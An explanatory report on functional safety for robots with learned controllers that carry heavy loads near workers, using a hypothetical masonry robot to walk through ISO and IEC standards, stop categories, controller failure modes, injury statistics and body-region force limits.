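# Functional safety of AI-controlled robots that carry loads near workers

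## How machines are made safe, and what a learned controller changes

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on certain functions working correctly when a person needs them. For example, a press stops when a hand breaks a light beam, and a robot arm halts when someone opens the gate of its cell. Engineers have long built such functions around machines that repeat a fixed program. Some robots that carry blocks, boxes and tools among workers now run on a learned controller, which is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from hand-written rules. The methods of functional safety still apply to these robots, but some of the assumptions behind those methods no longer hold.

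One example is a hypothetical mobile masonry robot with a wheeled platform, an arm and a gripper. It picks 17 kg and 25 kg concrete blocks off a pallet, carries them along a wall and sets them in mortar that a mason has spread. The mason works within reach of the arm for most of the shift and usually looks at the trowel, not at the robot. Cameras feed images to a learned controller, which chooses how the platform and arm move.

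### Hazard, risk and safety function

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2025), the draft of its second edition, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The moving block is a hazard, and so is a block that hangs still in the gripper above the mason's foot. A 25 kg block at a height of 1.5 m stores about 370 joules of energy, and gravity releases that energy if the gripper lets go.

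Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs. According to ISO, that probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The mason's exposure is high because he or she works beside the arm for hours, and the chance of avoiding harm is low because the mason is watching the mortar. Of the three factors, the control engineer can reduce only the likelihood of the hazardous event, which here is a block moving where it should not. ISO also warns that designers should not treat a short or empty accident record as a sign of low risk, which matters for any new kind of robot.

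A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately raise the risk. Stopping when the mason steps too close is a safety function, but laying the block level is not. Whether steering the arm is one depends on how else the mason is protected. If a separate device reliably stops the robot before it can reach the mason, a steering error only delays the work and perhaps breaks a block. Without that device, every steering error immediately raises the risk, so steering becomes a safety function and its designer has to prove it as one. Much of the engineering around learned controllers aims to keep them from performing safety functions.

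A safety function must bring the machine to a safe state when something goes wrong. For most machines, the safe state is standstill. A safeguard stops the machine automatically, which is called a protective stop. A person can also stop it with the emergency stop button, but engineers treat the button as a supplement to safeguards because it helps only if someone sees the danger in time and has a hand free.

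### The order of risk reduction, and who carries it out

ISO 12100 prescribes an order for reducing risk, and the draft keeps the order of the 2010 edition. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, then adds safeguards if that is not enough. The designer addresses any remaining risk in the information for use, which includes instructions, warnings, and advice on training and protective equipment. ISO justifies this order by experience. Features built into the machine tend to keep working, but even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions.

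The first step can only go so far for the masonry robot, because the wall needs blocks of 17 kg and 25 kg, which the designer cannot make lighter. The maker can still cap the speed of the arm and the height of the carry, round the edges of the gripper, and choose a gripper that holds the block by a spring or a self-locking mechanism, so that the block does not fall if the power is cut. The maker can also place the robot on one side of the wall and the mason on the other. A scanner that triggers a protective stop belongs to the second step, and a briefing for the mason to the third. ISO does not allow the briefing to replace either of the first two steps. It also tells designers to take into account that workers may be tempted to defeat a safeguard that slows the work, as masons will be if the robot halts every time they reach for mortar.

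The maker, the integrator and the employer share these duties. The maker builds the robot, the integrator adds the gripper, sensors, safeguards and layout needed for a particular application, and the employer has people working near it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual for the US workplace-safety regulator's inspectors, assigns most of the safeguarding to the maker and the integrator, and assigns procedures, supervision, training and protective equipment to the employer. The integrator must make sure someone completes and documents a risk assessment before the robot goes into service. The employer must check that the integrator did the job, and later that stopping distances and safety settings have not changed. OSHA wants a separate assessment even for two identical robots in one plant, because the parts they handle and the walls and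 walkways around them differ. The manual builds on a 2012 US standard, so its details predate the current international rules, but those rules divide the duties in the same way.

The current rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine and leaves the finished application to Part 2. It also excludes the hazards of movement when the arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A maker who fully complies with Part 1 has therefore addressed the masonry robot's arm but not its driving.

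Learning makes the division between the designer's and the employer's duties somewhat less clear. Suppose the employer is unhappy with how the robot handles a new type of block and has the controller retrained on images from the site. The draft of ISO 12100 notes that "the designer" can include the user who makes a safety-relevant modification. On a plain reading, the employer may take on a designer's duties by having the controller retrained.

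### Grades of reliability

A safety function can itself fail, but not every failure is dangerous. A faulty scanner that stops the robot for no reason delays the mason by a minute, while one that stops detecting people and lets the robot drive on puts the mason in danger. Functional safety grades a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously.

The usual measure is PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure of the safety function per hour. The function's grade depends on its PFHd and on requirements for how engineers design it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the fourth edition of ISO 13849-1, has five performance levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose. There are four, but machinery normally needs only the first three. The more a function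 must reduce risk, the higher the grade it needs. The grade belongs to one safety function, not the whole robot, so a brochure that advertises "a PL d robot" doesn't specify which function has that grade.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop with a total PFHd of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which earns PL e, the top of the scale. That comes to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or some 15,500 years, of continuous running. The figure means that if 15,500 such circuits ran round the clock, about one a year would fail dangerously, not that a single circuit would last 15,500 years.

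### Three ways to stop

The standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories. They differ in what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens | The masonry robot in mid-carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints and the arm halts hard |
| 1 | The control system brings the robot to rest, then power goes off | The arm slows in a controlled way, then the brakes hold it |
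| 2 | The control system brings the robot to rest and power stays on | The motors hold arm and block still, ready to resume |

(ISO 13849-1 also uses the word "category", with the labels B and 1 to 4, for the internal structure of a safety circuit. The two scales have nothing to do with each other.)

Category 2 suits a robot that has to stop often for a person nearby. OSHA describes this as a monitored standstill, in which the motors keep their power, a safety function checks that nothing moves, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. Keeping the power on lets work resume faster and reduces wear on the switching hardware. However, the stop relies on working electronics for as long as it lasts. A category 1 stop relies on them only until the robot is at rest, and a category 0 stop hardly relies on them at all. If the learned controller did the slowing down in a category 1 or 2 stop, its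 errors would affect the stop, which is a good reason to give that job to simpler software.

### Why the classical method works

Classical safety engineering starts from specified behaviour. *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (German Social Accident Insurance, DGUV, 2023) explains that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to define each safety function in detail in a safety requirements specification. For example, an engineer can build a system to meet the requirement "When the scanner detects an object within two metres, the arm stops within half a second" and test whether it does. The robot's ordinary program never had to meet the same standard. OSHA lists unexpected movements and software errors among the normal hazards of robots, and applies the stricter design and testing requirements only to the safety-related parts of the control system.

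The method then separates two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but tests on many identical parts show how often failures occur. A contactor, the heavy switch that cuts power to a motor, lasts for a known number of switching cycles, from which an engineer can calculate a PFHd. Two contactors in series are far safer than one because they seldom fail together.

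A systematic error comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. It is present from the time the mistake is made, may affect every machine of that design, and appears whenever the right conditions occur. Replacing the part with a new one of the same type does not fix it. One accident in OSHA's manual is of this kind. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the robot struck the worker. OSHA lists missing safeguards and poor procedure as possible causes, but no broken part.

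Failure rates are of little use against errors of this kind. Engineers try to prevent them with careful specifications, restricted programming languages, reviews and tests. Handbooks such as IFA (2017), a report from the research institute of the German accident insurers, cover the prevention of these systematic failures separately from component reliability.

Lastly, machine safety relies on standstill being safe. A robot on a stable base, with its brakes on and its gripper locked, stays harmless without power or computation. Cutting the power is therefore the right response to any fault inside it, even one the engineers understand poorly. This means they need to understand much less about the rest of the machine.

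### What changes with a learned controller

Nobody can write down everything a learned controller should do. Engineers can state the aim, "place the block and never touch the mason", and choose the training data, but they can't list every scene the cameras will capture. In scenes that fall between those in the training data, the controller does whatever training happened to produce. A mason kneeling under a dust sheet may be an unfamiliar input, a situation unlike those in the data, and a tester can't use a specification to predict what the arm will do next. In its draft, ISO asks designers to record limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of data used in training. That helps, but a description of the data doesn't fully specify the controller's behaviour.

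The fault is also present in every copy of the model. If the maker ships 200 masonry robots with one trained model, a scene that fools the first will fool the rest. Within a single robot, the shared fault defeats the old practice of installing two of each component for redundancy. If a sensor misses a person once in 1,000 encounters, two sensors with independent faults both miss once in a million. Two copies of one model given the same image still both miss once in 1,000. ISO calls several failures from a single cause common cause failure. Two different models do better than two copies, though how much better is hard to say if both learned from similar data.

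A learned controller can also make errors when no part is broken. Self-tests in a safety circuit check for a welded contact, a dead sensor or a corrupted message. When the controller mistakes a grey jacket for a grey block, every component is working and every self-test passes. Engineers can still count such errors per hour, but unlike a contactor's failure rate, this rate depends on what the robot encounters, so it can rise suddenly when the robot moves to a site with different light or clothing.

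A learned controller's errors are systematic errors, which ordinary software has always had. The draft of ISO 12100 lists both software errors and the "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" as causes of malfunction. The second phrase fits a system that keeps learning in use. A model that the maker freezes before delivery does not evolve, so its errors seem to belong with ordinary design deficiencies. The new difficulty is that the usual remedies against systematic error all depend on a specification, and a learned controller lacks a complete one.

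### Three roles for a learned model

How much this matters depends on what the model does in the robot. In the masonry robot, it decides where the arm and the platform go. This is the easiest role to make safe, because engineers never relied on the ordinary motion program for safety either. A conventional safeguard that stops the robot near a person can therefore work in much the same way with a learned program. However, the safeguard has to handle anything the controller may command, and stopping the robot does not protect anyone from a block that the gripper has already released.

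A model can also serve as the safeguard. A camera with a trained person detector may replace the laser scanner, because it can distinguish a mason from a stack of blocks and so avoids needless stops. A missed detection is then a dangerous failure of the safety function. The function needs a performance level, but missed detections have no wear-out rate from which to calculate one.

A learned model may also keep a walking robot upright. Cutting the power to such a robot does not put it in a safe state. Ding and colleagues at Siemens point out that a two-legged robot falls when it loses power, so a protective stop has to end in active balancing, and they found no established way to certify that part of the stop. Hand-written balancing software has the same problem, but a learned model also lacks a specification.

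One robot can combine these roles. The masonry robot stands on wheels and will not topple when its brakes close, but a maker might use one camera model both to steer the arm and to detect the mason. If that model failed to detect a mason hidden by a dust sheet, neither the steering nor the safeguard would respond to the mason's presence.

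## How a rare control error reaches a person

A learned controller could fail to notice a mason under a dust sheet many times without hurting anyone, because the mason would usually be out of the arm's reach or a scanner would stop the arm in time. A control error injures someone only if several other conditions follow, so the chance that an error causes an injury depends on how likely each of those conditions is once the error has happened.

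### People and scenes that the controller misreads

Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the block on the wall" into motion commands. Such a model may have no separate step for detecting people. Without one, the only sign that the model has missed a mason kneeling by the wall is a path that runs through the spot where the mason is.

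A robot sometimes blocks its own view. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, that a reaching arm can hide an object from the camera. A masonry robot with a camera at its wrist holds a concrete block right in front of the lens, so the view is worst in the direction the block is moving.

Even with a clear view, the model may not respond to what is there. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Models that completed over 90% of the original tasks completed 0% of the changed ones. Some made the same grasping motion even after the testers replaced the target with an unrelated object. These models had apparently memorised movements, so a robot controlled by one may not change course when a worker's hand is in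 the way.

An ordinary change can give a robot an unfamiliar input. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot-control models on simulated tasks while varying seven features: object layout, camera angle, the robot's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes to the camera angle or starting posture cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, apparently because the models mostly ignored it. On a building site, a plank that knocks the camera out of line or a platform that parks slightly askew would have a similar effect.

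Both groups counted unfinished tasks in simulation, and a task can fail without endangering anyone, as when an arm stops short of a cup. Their figures are evidence of how easily a controller departs from what its makers expect, but they are of little use for estimating how often it would hit someone. Given these figures, nobody should assume that a success rate measured in a familiar laboratory will hold at a work site.

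*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) graded 324 published robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most models were strong in one or two areas and weak elsewhere. A language model helped with the review, and the reviewers compared its judgements with those of experts. Because this was a literature review, some of the gaps may be features that developers built but did not describe.

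Gaps in training data make the problem worse once something has gone wrong. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, found that detailed recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce. A controller trained mostly on successful work has few examples of a block catching on the edge of the wall, so the snag is an unfamiliar input and the controller's next command is hard to predict.

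### Errors in motion and timing

Small errors can build up over a movement. Each command moves the arm and changes the next camera image, which affects the next command. If the arm drifts a centimetre from the paths in the training data, the controller gets a slightly unfamiliar image and may respond with a slightly worse command.

As a simple worst case, suppose a carry consists of *T* commands, each with a small chance *ε* of taking the arm off the familiar path, and the controller never brings it back. The chance of leaving the path during the carry is about *εT*. On average, half the commands remain when this happens, so the expected number of bad commands is about *εT*²/2. A 20-second carry at 50 commands per second has 1,000 commands. With *ε* at one in 100,000, about one carry in 100 goes wrong, and the average is five bad commands per carry. If the controller corrected each slip at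 once, the average would be 0.01. Doubling the length of the carry quadruples the average without correction but only doubles it with immediate correction.

Real controllers often recover from drift, because each new image gives them a chance to correct the path. But they may not, because an arm that has drifted is in effect starting again from an unusual posture. *LIBERO-Plus* found that changing the starting posture was one of the two changes that hurt the tested models most.

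Many models produce a batch of commands at a time, perhaps a second of motion, and then compute the next batch from a newer image. The commanded position can jump suddenly where two batches meet, for example if the old batch passes a stack of blocks on the left and the new one passes it on the right. A jump of 10 cm between two commands 20 milliseconds apart requires a speed of 5 m/s. The motors can't reach that speed, but the arm lurches as they accelerate toward the new position.

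Late computation makes such jumps more likely, because the robot has moved on by the time the new batch is ready. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) tested this by adding delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds on a two-armed robot. With a common method that averages overlapping batches, the arms oscillated so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop, an ordinary safeguard. The paper's proposed method fits each new batch to the motion already under way, and the added delay did not reduce its performance.

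Delay is also dangerous when the motion stays smooth. Gao and colleagues note that a target can be geometrically right and still out of date by the time the robot acts on it. Suppose the robot acts on a camera image that is 200 milliseconds old, while its arm and a mason move towards each other. At 1 m/s the arm has covered 20 cm since the image was taken, and at 1.6 m/s the mason has covered 32 cm, so the gap between them is 52 cm smaller than the image shows.

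A position error can also produce a large force once the block touches something. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the commanded position is inside a stiff surface, the arm keeps pushing towards a point it cannot reach. Suppose the arm and the block together give way by 1 mm for every 50 N. A 5 mm error in the height of the wall then presses the block down with 250 N. That may only squeeze out some mortar, but the mason's fingers could be under the block.

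### Wrong assumptions about the load

Gao and colleagues note that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. The masonry robot's two kinds of block, for example, might look nearly the same from the front. If the control software uses a mass of 17 kg for a block that weighs 25 kg, the motors provide about 78 N too little lift, and the arm sags until the software corrects the error. If the two masses are swapped, the arm pushes upwards with about 78 N more force than it needs.

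The heavier block also takes longer to stop. If only the load is counted, the same braking force needs 47% more distance to stop 25 kg than 17 kg. The arm's own mass makes the real difference smaller, but a safety distance calculated for the lighter block is still too short. A 25 kg block gripped 10 cm from its centre also twists the gripper with about 25 newton metres and may swing round, leaving a corner sticking out where the software has no record of one.

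The grip can fail completely. Two jaws that hold a block by friction must satisfy

2*μF* ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*)

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *F* the force of each jaw, *m* the mass of the block, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *a* any upward acceleration. With jaws that press with 300 N each and a coefficient of 0.5, the gripper can hold 300 N, which is enough for the 245 N weight of the heavier block. If the block is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.3, the gripper holds only 180 N and the block slips.

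Stopping can cause the same failure. When the arm brakes hard while lowering a block, friction must slow the block as well as support its weight. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the dry block needs 370 N of friction, more than the 300 N available. A protective stop that keeps the arm from hitting the mason could therefore drop the block. From a height of 1.5 m, it lands in about 0.55 seconds. The arm jerks upwards because its motors are still applying the force that supported the block.

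A poor grip can be hard to detect because, as Gao and colleagues point out, closed jaws do not prove that the robot has secured the object. In their hypothetical example, a gripper closes without securing a cup, perhaps because the estimated position was out of date, the grasp did not suit the cup, or the motion came too late. The missed grasp looks the same in each case, so engineers need records from each component to find the cause. A robot without such records may try again even though its load is now loose on the edge of a pallet.

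### From anomaly to injury

Engineers can set out the route from an anomaly to an injury as a product:

*injuries per hour = A × D × R × S × C*

*A* is the number of anomalies per hour, *D* the chance that an anomaly produces a dangerous motion, *R* the chance that a person is then within reach, *S* the chance that the safeguard fails to stop the motion in time, and *C* the chance that the contact injures the person. *C* depends on speed, mass, shape and the part of the body hit.

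To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the masonry robot has one anomaly every ten hours, so *A* is 0.1. One anomaly in 20 produces a dangerous motion, the mason is within reach a fifth of the time, the safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, and three in ten contacts cause an injury. Multiplying these gives 0.0000003 injuries per hour. A fleet of 200 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would have 40,000 anomalies a year and about one injury every eight years.

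The multiplication is valid only if each factor is the probability given all the earlier events. *R* must be the chance that a person is within reach when the robot has just misbehaved, which can be very different from the share of the shift the mason usually spends there.

### People approach a robot that has misbehaved

When a robot drops a block or stops halfway along the wall, someone goes to see what is wrong. US workers have died in such situations. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. The study was done for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety. The records of 24 deaths mention maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of those records describe the kind of maintenance, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking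 for a fault.

Layne describes a case similar to that of the masonry robot. A worker approached a laser-guided forklift to remove debris that was obstructing it, and while he was doing so, the forklift restarted and crushed him.

The usual protection is to cut the power and lock the switch before going near the robot. But the worker often needs the power on to find the fault. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, a specialist, Taubitz, estimates that about 95% of repairs after a breakdown require power at some point. That is one practitioner's guess, but it explains why the lockout rule is hard to follow completely.

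The example above changes a good deal if the mason comes over after one anomaly in ten. The mason is then certainly within reach. Suppose also that one time in 20 somebody has switched the safeguard off, or it does not cover where the mason is now standing.

| Factor | Mason keeps working | Mason comes to clear the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies per hour (*A*) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous motion (*D*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
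| Person within reach (*R*) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Safeguard fails or is off (*S*) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Contact injures (*C*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Injuries per hour | 0.00000027 | 0.0000075 |

The total is now about 26 times the first estimate, or three injuries a year across the fleet instead of one every eight years. Nearly all of them come from the 10% of anomalies that bring the mason over to the robot. A safeguard that failed a tenth as often would improve only the left-hand column and cut the total by about 3%. A safe way to clear faults would prevent far more injuries, as would a controller that rarely requests help.

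Some causes raise several factors at once even if nobody walks over. Cement dust can spoil the controller's camera image and the scanner's measurement at the same time. A block that is heavier than the software expects makes the arm dip, lengthens the arm's stopping distance and hits harder. If one camera model both steers the arm and detects people, *D* and *S* rise together. An engineer who measures each factor in a separate test under good conditions will miss these combined effects.

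### What injury records contain

Layne searched the narratives in the US census of fatal occupational injuries for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. The other nine may include deaths such as a fall from a robot during repairs, which Layne also counted. Most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots, so such deaths were occurring long before learned controllers arrived. A learned controller that jams or stops more often would expose more workers to the same danger.

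The count is probably too low, as Layne says, because a short narrative may never use the word "robot". However, Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives a higher, earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Layne excluded records in which "robot" only described the person's usual job, which might explain part of the difference. The total is not a good basis for fine comparisons, because two counts from the same institute can differ by a third.

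OSHA's *Accident Search Results* list later deaths. A search for "robot" returns reports of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another whose head was crushed in a die in August 2023. It also returns a report of an employee who died of natural causes, so anyone counting robot deaths has to read each entry first.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied nonfatal injuries in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*. They identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that US employers send to OSHA.

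| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

A mobile masonry robot could cause both kinds, with its arm and gripper above and its wheels below. Sanders and her co-authors call for guards and collision avoidance that detect individual limbs. A system that recognises a standing person may not react to a hand reaching past the edge of the wall.

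In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of the claims. Another 21% involved overexertion, such as straining a back while loading a robot, so people can be hurt working with a robot even when there is no control error.

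Only 15 of the Ohio claims came from construction, but they had the highest average cost, at nearly $86,000. Five falls, slips or trips accounted for 99% of the total cost of these claims. A mason who steps back from a moving arm could fall from a scaffold without the arm touching them, and the chain above has no factor for injuries without contact. Fifteen claims in 20 years are too few to show a trend, but a site risk assessment should include such falls.

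The number of Ohio claims per year fell by about half over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts and the state system leaves out most of the very large employers. The decline could therefore reflect safer robots or fewer workers near robots at the covered firms.

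South Korean records also come mostly from factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 355 happened in manufacturing and 14 in services and construction combined.

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) comes closest to describing the chain from anomaly to injury. It sorts 303 accident reports into seven recurring patterns. Over 60% of the accidents involved unexpected activation, in which the robot starts when the person does not expect it. Sensor and signal errors accounted for fewer accidents but became more frequent in later years. That increase does not show that learned models are at fault, because a loose cable or a dirty light-beam sensor would also count as such an error.

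### The death in Goseong

On 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. Its arm pressed him against the conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. According to CBS News (2023), he worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine was working properly.

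In an early account, the Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency and the police, reported that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box, the explanation that made the case famous. A day later, the police said in the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine, though they were still investigating whether it was defective or badly designed.

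None of these accounts establishes that a learned model was involved. "Identified the man as a box" suggests a camera that classifies objects, but it could also describe a simple light beam that triggers the arm to pick up whatever interrupts it. The man was inspecting the robot's sensors, so he may well have set off such a signal himself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 599* lists the death as an AI incident and the developer of the alleged AI system as unknown. Anyone who cites that entry as evidence of an AI failure is relying on the first news reports.

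It is well established that the robot moved while a man was inspecting it. SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death* mentions another South Korean case from March of the same year, in which a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan crushed and seriously injured a worker who was examining it. In both cases, the person was close to the robot for a task outside normal operation.

### Humanoid robots on film and in court

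Public reports of dangerous humanoid robots from 2025 are harder to assess. Footage that circulated in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a Chinese-made humanoid, violently flailing its arms and legs near two workers while hanging from a small crane, but it does not show the cause. Developers often train the balance software of such robots in simulation with the feet on the ground, and hanging in the air would be an unfamiliar input for software trained this way. This could explain the flailing, but so could a faulty sensor, a wrong setting or a mistaken command from the operator.

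In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that it dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

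The filing and the denial are facts, but the warning, the gash and the reason for the dismissal are allegations. Figure controls its robots with a vision-language-action model called Helix, so a learned model may have been in control when the robot hit the door, if it did. A motor drive fault or an engineer's test command could equally explain the damage. The claim about skulls concerns strength, and a robot with hand-written software could be just as strong. The case doesn't show how often learned controllers fail, but it is a reason to measure the masonry robot's contact forces before people work near it.

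### Missing controllers and missing hours

Injury records rarely identify the controller. The Ohio claims contain only one to three sentences on each accident. In 55% of cases, Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot had a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power. Such accounts are unlikely to mention whether the motion program was written by hand or trained. The researchers also classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, but they used the term for applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, so the figure is not the share of robots designed for contact with people.

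The records also don't include how many hours people worked near each type of robot. Sanders and her co-authors found more than twice as many accidents with stationary robots as with mobile ones, but without those hours nobody can say which type is more dangerous. The comparison between learned and hand-written controllers has the same problem, and ISO's warning about short accident records applies directly to it. Nearly all the records cover years when learned controllers were rare outside laboratories, so they would likely show few injuries from learned controllers even if these were much more dangerous per hour.

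Compensation claims also leave out near misses. If the masonry robot swings a block through the place where the mason stood a minute earlier, no one files a claim, even though the controller made the same error as in a fatal accident. Similarly, Layne treated his counts of maintenance cases and robot cells as lower bounds because he had only narratives to work from, and a narrative may omit a circumstance that was present.

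Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number. The model number would not be enough for a learned controller, because two robots of the same model may run different versions of the trained software. An investigator would also need the software version, the camera images, the commands from the last seconds before the accident, and the state of the safeguard. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of hours that the same version had run near people.

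## What a carried load does to a body

The fleet example used an invented value of 0.3 for the chance that a contact injures the person, which is the last factor in the chain from anomaly to injury. A realistic value depends on how hard the block hits and whether the body can move away from it.

### Free impact and clamping

A block that hits a mason in the back pushes the mason forward, and the two soon separate. If the mason is standing against a scaffold, the same block presses the mason into the poles. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, calls the first case transient contact and the second quasi-static contact. The plainer terms are free impact and clamping.

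Force limits are lower for clamping than for free impact because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. In a free impact, the body gives way, so the force rises and falls within about a tenth of a second. A clamped body part can't give way, so the force lasts as long as the motors keep pushing. ISO/TS 15066 sets the boundary between brief and lasting contact at half a second. A brief contact is allowed up to twice the force of a lasting one, as *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains.

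Clamping often begins with a blow, in which case the higher limit applies for the first half-second and the lower one after that. A blow followed by clamping is especially dangerous at high speed. In *From Head to Toe*, a talk on volunteer tests at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow a fast blow against a trapped body part.

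Building sites have many surfaces that a worker can be trapped against. Breloff, Earnest and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Construction*, describe two workers who were seriously injured when they were caught between a demolition robot and a solid structure. The death in Goseong also involved clamping.

The masonry robot can exceed a clamping limit without pushing. The limit for a clamped hand is 140 N, and at rest the 25 kg block presses down with 245 N and the 17 kg block with 167 N. Even if the gripper sets either block down gently on the mason's fingers, the block's weight exceeds the limit.

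### Force limits for each part of the body

Under power and force limiting, a robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure must stay below the limits set for each body region. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the values ISO adopted in ISO/TS 15066. The last column below comes from an older recommendation by BGIA (2009), the German insurers' research institute, now called IFA.

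| Body region | Clamping, ISO/TS 15066 | Free impact, ISO/TS 15066 | Free impact, BGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 250 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 210 N |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 300 N | 190 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 180 N |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 170 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no value | 175 N |
| Face | 65 N | no value | 90 N |
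| Foot | no value | no value | 160 N |

A contact has to stay within pressure limits as well as force limits. The pressure limit for a clamped back or shoulder is 160 to 210 N/cm², depending on the spot, and the limit for a free impact is double that. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, notes that pressure matters most for sharp-edged workpieces and tools, and force for broad or padded surfaces.

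The contact limits are still current. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried them unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for the finished robot application. That edition now applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, not to robots themselves, and the masonry robot's application includes the block. ISO has also drafted contact limits for machinery in general, in ISO/TR 21260. These would cover the body only up to the shoulders, but ISO sent the final draft back to the committee.

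To check an application, the integrator runs the robot against a fixed measuring device. A spring in the device imitates the stiffness of the body region, 35 N/mm for the back, and sensors record force and pressure at least 1,000 times a second. DGUV disregards any limit on speed or force that is not a safety function, so the integrator must switch such limits off for the test or assume the worst case. If a learned controller carried every block in its trials at 0.3 m/s, but only its training keeps it at that speed, the test has to use the highest speed the arm can reach.

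In 2017 DGUV considered large, angular and heavy workpieces like the masonry robot's unsuitable for power and force limiting, because their inertia normally pushes the force and pressure above the limits.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The limits are forces, but a designer needs to know how fast the arm may move. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them, and Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. A robot of mass *m*_R hits a body part of mass *m*_H at relative speed *v*, and the spring, with stiffness *k*, represents the soft tissue. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that the robot or the body acts with at the point of contact, in the direction of impact.

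The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed. Total momentum stays the same, so that shared speed is *m*_R*v* / (*m*_R + *m*_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the contact. The difference is

½*μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R

and it has gone into the spring. A spring under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit *F*:

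*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

The reduced mass, *μ*, is always smaller than either of the two masses, so it can't exceed the mass of the body part however heavy the robot is. In a free impact, the permitted speed therefore levels off as the robot gets heavier instead of falling to zero.

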